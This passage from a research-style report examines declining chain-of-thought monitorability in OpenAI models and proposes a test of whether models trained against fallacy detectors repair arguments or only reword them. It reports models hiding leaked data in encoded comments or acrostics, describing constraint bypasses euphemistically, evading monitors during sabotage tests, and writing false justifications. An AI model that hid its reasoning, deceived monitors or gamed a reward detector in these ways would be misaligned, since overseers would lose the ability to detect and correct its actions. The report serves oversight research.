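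In OpenAI's other experiments, nearly all with more graded samples than GPT-5.4 Thinking had, the pressure didn't change the features of reasoning that OpenAI tested, such as how confident the text was. But rarer features might respond differently. In Redwood's example, a model that occasionally mentions a misaligned goal in its reasoning learns to stop mentioning it, and its monitorability score could stay the same because the rest of the reasoning hasn't changed. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%.

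An average fallacy score has the same weakness. If a model learned to disguise one uncommon type of fallacy, the average might barely move.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information. Astra also scored lower on monitorability than Sol at most reasoning lengths, both for monitors that read only the chain of thought and for those that read everything.

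Much of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared in several tests, but not in two others. One of those two added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought appeared to be independent of that opinion.

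Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in older models. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the company's researchers gave models hints about test questions in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often made up false justifications. A monitor that checked only whether the written reasons supported the answer could miss what had influenced the answer.

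The impossible coding tasks provide the closest parallel to rewording. Sol's reasoning tended to state openly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra's often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI calls this mildly euphemistic but not necessarily deliberate, and attributes much of the difference in this test to where the monitor drew the line between acceptable and suspicious reasoning. Still, the milder description made the same behaviour harder to catch, much as calling the talk-show host a "respected broadcaster" makes the fallacy harder to catch.

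Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and answers did better than they had with Sol, but a higher monitoring score doesn't always mean a more honest model. In a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra's score was higher because it usually hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

OpenAI also tested the models in a reconstruction of its own infrastructure, instructing them to sabotage its systems and evade detection. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that was designed for the test and also had access to the actions caught nearly all the sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning.

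Despite these results, OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. Many destructive actions are obvious without any reasoning text, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. But Astra is also harder to monitor, so the monitor may have missed some cases, and the flag counts don't show how much of the difference this explains.

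### Possible causes

OpenAI was still investigating why Astra had become better at controlling its reasoning. It was fairly confident that direct grading wasn't responsible and quite confident that changes to the architecture weren't either. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and the increase correlated with Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning.

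The rise during training is surprising because in OpenAI's earlier study, the controllability of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell more than tenfold as reinforcement learning continued. OpenAI warned at the time that it didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low.

Astra's looped Transformer architecture had already caused a public dispute. Looped Transformers pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that their main worry was the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's denial covers only controllability, so it doesn't rule out that the architecture helped Astra solve more problems without written reasoning.

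In a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought after some architectural changes, and when their base model predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers expect monitoring models through their reasoning to become harder as models become more capable. But in some of the tests, according to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

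The comparison between Astra and Sol shows that monitorability fell in a system that people use, which a laboratory experiment on a small model can't show. But the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish the cause. OpenAI would have to train another version of Astra with only one feature changed to test that, and its discussion of Astra's monitorability doesn't describe such a run. The correlation with unwritten reasoning could mean that one ability produces the other, or that better training produces both.

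### Reports since October 2026

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release. Repeated measurements could show when a decline begins, but they wouldn't isolate the cause. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded from the institute's own tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

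One of the institute's tests suggests that a monitor can perform worse when it reads the reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a security simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the increase or give the number of records compared. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. Another possibility is that the written reasoning included plausible justifications for actions that the monitor would otherwise have flagged.

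## Ways to tell a repaired argument from a reworded one

Plausible wording can mislead two related models in the same way, so passing a second model's check is weak evidence that an argument has improved, and people have to judge at least some of the revised arguments. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind for a fallacy detector, but it would be fairly simple to run, and researchers have already tried most of its parts separately.

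### The test, step by step

The researchers start with arguments that the detector flags. Before anyone revises them, experts confirm that each one is fallacious and write down which critical question it fails. In the dry-summers example, the question is whether the source is an expert on climate. A vague question would let almost any revision count as a repair. The annotators for *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025), who were journalists and fact-checkers, called a question useful only if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, and they rejected questions general enough to fit any text.

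A model then revises each argument after seeing the detector's verdict, and the detector classifies the revision. The experts separately judge whether the revision answers the critical question the original failed. They shouldn't know the detector's new verdict or whether a text is an original or a revision.

Singh and colleagues used much the same procedure to check the sound arguments they had generated. Three undergraduate volunteers saw each argument with its scheme and critical question, but not the classifier's verdict, and rated it valid, invalid or borderline. The majority rating decided the result, and borderline never counted as valid. The researchers also hid eight known fallacies among the arguments. Two volunteers caught seven each, and the third caught six.

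The experts could adopt some of the rules that Singh and colleagues gave their generator. To repair an appeal to authority, the writer has to cite someone with relevant expertise. A hasty generalisation needs a larger and more systematic basis. A false dilemma needs a real third option or a reason why no other option is open in this case. The experts would have to add a rule for weakened conclusions, which Singh and colleagues mostly excluded.

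Suppose experts have confirmed 200 flagged fallacies, and a model revises them all with these invented results.

| Detector's new verdict | Repaired | Still faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Still flagged | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The pass rate is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The repair rate is 70 out of 200, or 35%, and the evasion rate (the share that pass while still faulty) is 90 out of 200, or 45%. A developer who saw only the detector's verdicts would believe the model had fixed more than twice as many arguments as it had. The 95% interval for the evasion rate runs from about 38% to 52%, so a sample of this size can show a serious problem but not a slight one.

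Some of the 90 evasions may not be rewordings. The model may have deleted the source and left a bare assertion, or invented a climatologist. If 15 of the 90 were like that, only 75 (37.5% of the total) would be rewordings. The experts should record these outcomes separately because they call for different remedies. They also have to check for new faults, since a revised argument can satisfy its old critical question and fail another.

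The same table shows how the detector would perform as a reward. It passes 86% of the repaired arguments and 69% of the faulty ones. The difference between these rates, J, is only 0.16. Rad and colleagues use J to predict the direction of training, and because it is positive, training on these verdicts should favour repair for now. If the model learned to disguise its fallacies so well that more than 86% of the faulty arguments passed, training would start to favour them.

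### Controls

Some of the 150 passes would have happened without any feedback. The detector flagged all 200 originals, some perhaps narrowly, and almost any rewrite would get a few of those past it. To find out how many, the researchers can ask the same model to improve the same arguments without showing it the verdicts. Suppose 100 of these revisions pass, 56 of them repaired and 44 still faulty, and another 10 are repaired but still flagged.

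| | With the verdicts | Without the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 75% | 50% |
| Repair rate | 35% | 33% |
| Evasion rate | 45% | 22% |

Here, the detector's verdicts raised the pass rate by 25 percentage points, and evasion accounted for 23 of those points. If the evasion rate had been 45% in both groups, the verdicts would not have caused the evasion. The explanation would be that the model is poor at repairing arguments and the detector is poor at recognising faults after a rewrite.

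The researchers should also include sound arguments that the detector flags by mistake. Scheme Foils can supply these, since Singh and colleagues' classifier flagged nearly 400 of its matched arguments. Experts would count how many are still sound after revision, and how many have lost a source or evidence that readers could have used.

A second detector not used in training can help show what kind of evasion has occurred. If it flagged nearly all the originals and still flags 70 of the 90 evasions, the model has probably exploited weaknesses specific to the first detector. If it passes most of the evasions too, the two detectors may share a weakness, as the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment did. A detector with a different design would be a better check than another language model with a similar prompt.

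When a developer trains a model on the verdicts, researchers would need to repeat the test at several points during training, using arguments the model has not trained on. A pass rate that keeps rising while the repair rate stays flat would indicate that the model is learning to evade. Mixing some earlier revisions into each new batch would show whether the experts have become stricter or more lenient. Testing 200 arguments at five points with three experts takes 3,000 judgments for a single training run. Zhou and Tao got opposite results from runs that differed only in their random seed, so a reliable answer would require several runs.

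### Tools that look past the wording

The experts have so many judgments to make that an automatic tool would be useful for deciding which revisions they should read first. It would have to respond more to the argument's reasoning than to its phrasing.

One approach is to answer the critical questions automatically. *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence, 2025) uses two models for this. The first identifies the argument's scheme, which determines the critical questions, and the second outputs yes or no for each question. In one example, the argument is that gun owners should have to pass a background check and receive training, much as drivers need a licence. The first model should classify this as an argument from analogy. One critical question for analogies is whether the cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison.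 If the second model outputs yes, the user learns that the argument is doubtful and why.

The best model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, answered the questions with an F1 score of 73.9 when given background evidence that the annotators had collected. It still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, whether the correct answer was yes or no. GPT-4 scored about 63 with or without the evidence, and wrongly answered yes to 53.3% of the questions whose correct answer was no. Schemes in this collection have about three questions each. A model that answers each question correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only 42% of the time.

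The first model is even easier to defeat. It had an F1 score of 99.2 out of 100 for identifying the scheme in arguments that GPT-4 had written to a template, with every premise stated. On arguments from real broadcast debates, where people leave premises unstated, its score fell to 1.0. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence raised this to 44.8 by merging the 20 schemes into eight groups and training on some of the debates. A rewording that mentions the talk-show host only in a subordinate clause might have the same effect as an unstated premise. If the first model doesn't detect that the argument relies on somebody's word, the question about expertise never reaches the second model.

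*TRACE* (2026) scores an argument partly by the share of applicable critical questions it answers. This gives credit for partial improvement, but it can hide the most important failure. An argument that cites the talk-show host could answer four of the six questions for expert opinion and get 0.67 on this part of the score, although those four answers don't make up for his lack of expertise.

Another approach translates the argument into formal logic. Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, have a language model separate the premises from the conclusion, identify the people, things and properties mentioned, and add background knowledge that connects the properties. A program called a solver then searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. One of their examples goes from a single tall man who loved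 cheese to the conclusion that all tall people like it:

$$\exists x\,(\text{Tall}(x) \land \text{Loves}(x, \text{cheese})) \Rightarrow \forall y\,(\text{Tall}(y) \Rightarrow \text{Likes}(y, \text{cheese}))$$

The background knowledge is that people like what they love and love what they like. The solver finds a counterexample, a tall person named Jane who need not like cheese, so the argument is invalid.

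This method caught 80% of fallacies from climate news when GPT-4o did the translation, compared with 42% when Lalwani and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for a verdict. But the translation also produced more false alarms, about 20% compared with 2%, judging by the reported precision. On quiz-style fallacies, asking directly did much better (an F1 of 0.96 compared with 0.78), possibly because GPT-4o had seen those examples in training. The sound texts were simple inferences, such as that two dogs fighting in a field are outside, so the false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how either method would treat sound arguments that resemble fallacies.

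Background knowledge accounted for 54 of 100 errors that the researchers examined. A missing fact can make a sound argument look invalid, and a wrongly added one can make a fallacy look valid. Arguments from expert opinion are especially hard to handle because they are never strictly valid. Even the climatologist's argument needs an extra premise, roughly that what she says about rainfall is true. If the model adds the same premise for the talk-show host, the solver will pass his argument too. Rewording could encourage this mistake, since a model might take "has explained" to imply that the explanation is correct.

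Structural templates describe how a particular type of fallacy works instead of testing for strict validity. *Flee the Flaw* (Robbani, Reisert and colleagues, 2024) has 20 templates for four types of fallacy, each with slots to fill in. In one example, a student advises against advanced courses at Stanford because one course hurt their grades. The filled template shows that the course hurt grades, that it belongs to the group of advanced courses, and that the conclusion is negative about the whole group. This makes the faulty step from one course to all of them easy to see.

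A researcher could fill in a template before and after a revision and compare the two. If only the wording changed, the slots should still refer to the same things. But models fill in templates badly. The best one, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, chose the right template 47% of the time and got both the template and every slot right 11% of the time, even when given the type of fallacy. These scores are lower than they should be because they required exact matches. For the argument that we must ban hairspray or the world will end, the annotators put "hairspray" in the slot, while the model put "ban hairspray" and so chose a different template with the same meaning. A change of template between drafts therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that the argument had changed.

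The templates also cover only arguments that recommend or oppose something because of its consequences. The claim that summers will keep getting drier probably wouldn't fit because it recommends nothing, but the version that calls for a reservoir might.

A last option is to give annotators strict linguistic tests. In *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus*, Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025) defined 25 fallacies by the elements a passage must contain, so no single suspicious word is enough to justify a label. A passage counts as a slippery slope only if it presents one event as an indirect cause of a second, more extreme event. Their example is a prediction that allowing pet cats will eventually lead to a pet alligator.

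People applied these tests fairly consistently, but models did not. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, correctly labelled only 3 of 14 fallacies, and GPT-4o labelled one. In some of its false alarms, o1 tended to find scapegoating where the text contained "blame", and personal attacks where it contained insults such as "charlatan", even though other required elements were missing. Listing the required elements in the prompt improved the results, but adding examples made them worse. Blodgett and colleagues suspect that the examples led the models to match vocabulary. Newer models may do better, and 14 fallacies are too few for a precise estimate.

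These four approaches would treat the dry-summers arguments differently. The host's argument and the climatologist's have the same structure, so neither the logical form nor a template can separate them without information about who the two people are. A tool that ignores wording completely may therefore also miss a genuine repair that consists of finding a better source. Critical-question answering can use information about the sources if someone supplies it. The linguistic tests deliberately avoid outside knowledge, but they include a label for vague sources, as in "scientists say". That label should catch "a leading authority has explained", which hides the host's identity, but it might also catch an unnamed climatologist.

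The experts in a repair test need to see the sources that the revised arguments cite, because knowing a source's identity is sometimes not enough to judge the argument. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) collects health claims that misrepresent real scientific papers. One claim, that hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19, relies on a study in which chloroquine reduced infection by a coronavirus. But the study involved no human patients, and the virus was not the one that causes Covid-19. Nobody could find these faults by reading the claim alone.

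### How far people agree

The repair test is only as reliable as the experts' judgments, and the tools are trained on or scored against similar judgments. Researchers usually measure agreement between judges with a coefficient that corrects for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence | The answer to a critical question | 0.42 |
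| Glockner and colleagues | The type of fallacy in a faulty step | 0.52 |
| Robbani and colleagues | The template that fits a fallacy | 0.54 |
| Blodgett and colleagues | The type of fallacy, leaving out passages that both people considered free of fallacies | 0.47–0.72 |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether an argument is valid | 0.69 |
| Blodgett and colleagues | Whether a passage contains a fallacy | 0.72–0.89 |

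The studies used different coefficients and texts, so small differences between the rows mean little. People seem to agree more about whether an argument is faulty than about what to call the fault. Glockner and colleagues found that more than one label could often describe the same error. A repair test shouldn't treat a change of label as a repair, and the experts don't need to name the fallacy.

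The lowest figure is the most worrying, because the experts in a repair test have to answer critical questions. If yes and no were equally common, an agreement of 0.42 would mean that two experts gave different answers on 58 of the 200 arguments (29%). Some of these disagreements presumably come from differences in what the experts know, so giving them all the same evidence about the sources should help. It would help less with questions that are matters of opinion.

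Mistakes that the experts share don't show up as disagreement. The hidden fallacies in Singh and colleagues' study give a rough way to correct for them. Let o be the share of arguments that the experts judge to be repaired, a the share of faulty arguments they wrongly accept, and b the share of repaired arguments they wrongly reject. The true repair rate is then

$$r = \frac{o - a}{1 - a - b}$$

The three volunteers missed 4 fallacies in 24 judgments, so a is about 0.17. If the experts in the 200-argument example missed faults at that rate and never judged a repaired argument faulty, the true repair rate would be 22% instead of 35%. Twenty-four judgments are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and a majority vote should do better than a single volunteer. Still, a small rate of missed faults makes a large difference when most of the arguments are faulty.

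Comparing two groups is safer. If the experts make the same mistakes in both, the difference between the groups shrinks but doesn't change direction. But revisions made to satisfy the detector may also be more convincing to the experts, as the trained model's wrong answers were to the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The researchers could check for this by hiding some reworded fallacies of their own among the arguments.

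Experts also overlook faults that nobody has pointed out to them. Glockner and colleagues found an average of 2.4 faulty steps per argument, and a single annotator found 72.5% of them. The real share may be lower, because the total included only the steps that somebody had found. Experts are therefore more likely to notice an old fault that remains, because they know to look for it, than a new one that the model has added.

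### What supports the main remedies

If a test finds a high evasion rate, a developer could improve the detector, add a check that the training can't influence, or stop using the detector as a reward. Nobody appears to have compared these remedies on fallacies, so most of the evidence comes from the experiments on detectors, software tests and lies.

Training the detector on better pairs of arguments has the most direct support, but the evidence covers only the detector's accuracy. Training on Singh's 703 pairs of similar arguments reduced both false alarms and missed fallacies. Singh and colleagues recommend adding sound arguments that share a scheme with each fallacy, but they haven't tested whether this improves detectors. CoCoLoFa found that 12 of 237 checked comments were sound arguments resembling fallacies, but decided that screening for them with critical questions wasn't worth the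 expense.

Training a detector on sound arguments that look fallacious mainly reduces its false alarms. To catch rewording, it also needs examples of fallacies that look sound, such as the 90 evasions in the repair test. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers became harder to fool after training on convincing mistakes, but this was in mathematics, where the researchers knew the right answers. No experiment has shown that a model trained against a better fallacy detector repairs more of its arguments.

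The evidence for held-out checks, which the developer keeps out of training, is stronger when the checks can establish what happened, as software tests did for Baker and colleagues and for Zhou and Tao. Language models used as held-out judges have been less dependable.

For arguments, the closest equivalent to a hidden test is a person who checks the inference and looks up the source. That person can check a random sample instead of every argument. If a tenth of the arguments that pass the detector were disguised fallacies, a random sample of 30 would contain at least one about 96% of the time. The sample has to come from the arguments that pass, because the flagged ones haven't evaded the detector.

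The most cautious remedy is to use the detector only for audits, so that its verdicts never affect the reward or which drafts are kept. Its verdicts should then stay informative, as the monitor's did in Baker and colleagues' baseline run. However, the developer gives up the better behaviour that training against accurate monitors and lie detectors sometimes produced.

Whether a reward based on the detector is worthwhile depends on how well the detector separates repaired arguments from disguised fallacies, which the repair test measures. With a J of only 0.16, as in the example, the reward would do little to encourage repair and could soon encourage evasion, so auditing looks like the better choice. Auditing works only if the developer doesn't tune the training until the flags disappear. Choosing among training runs by how few flags they produce can also favour a model that has learned to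 reword.
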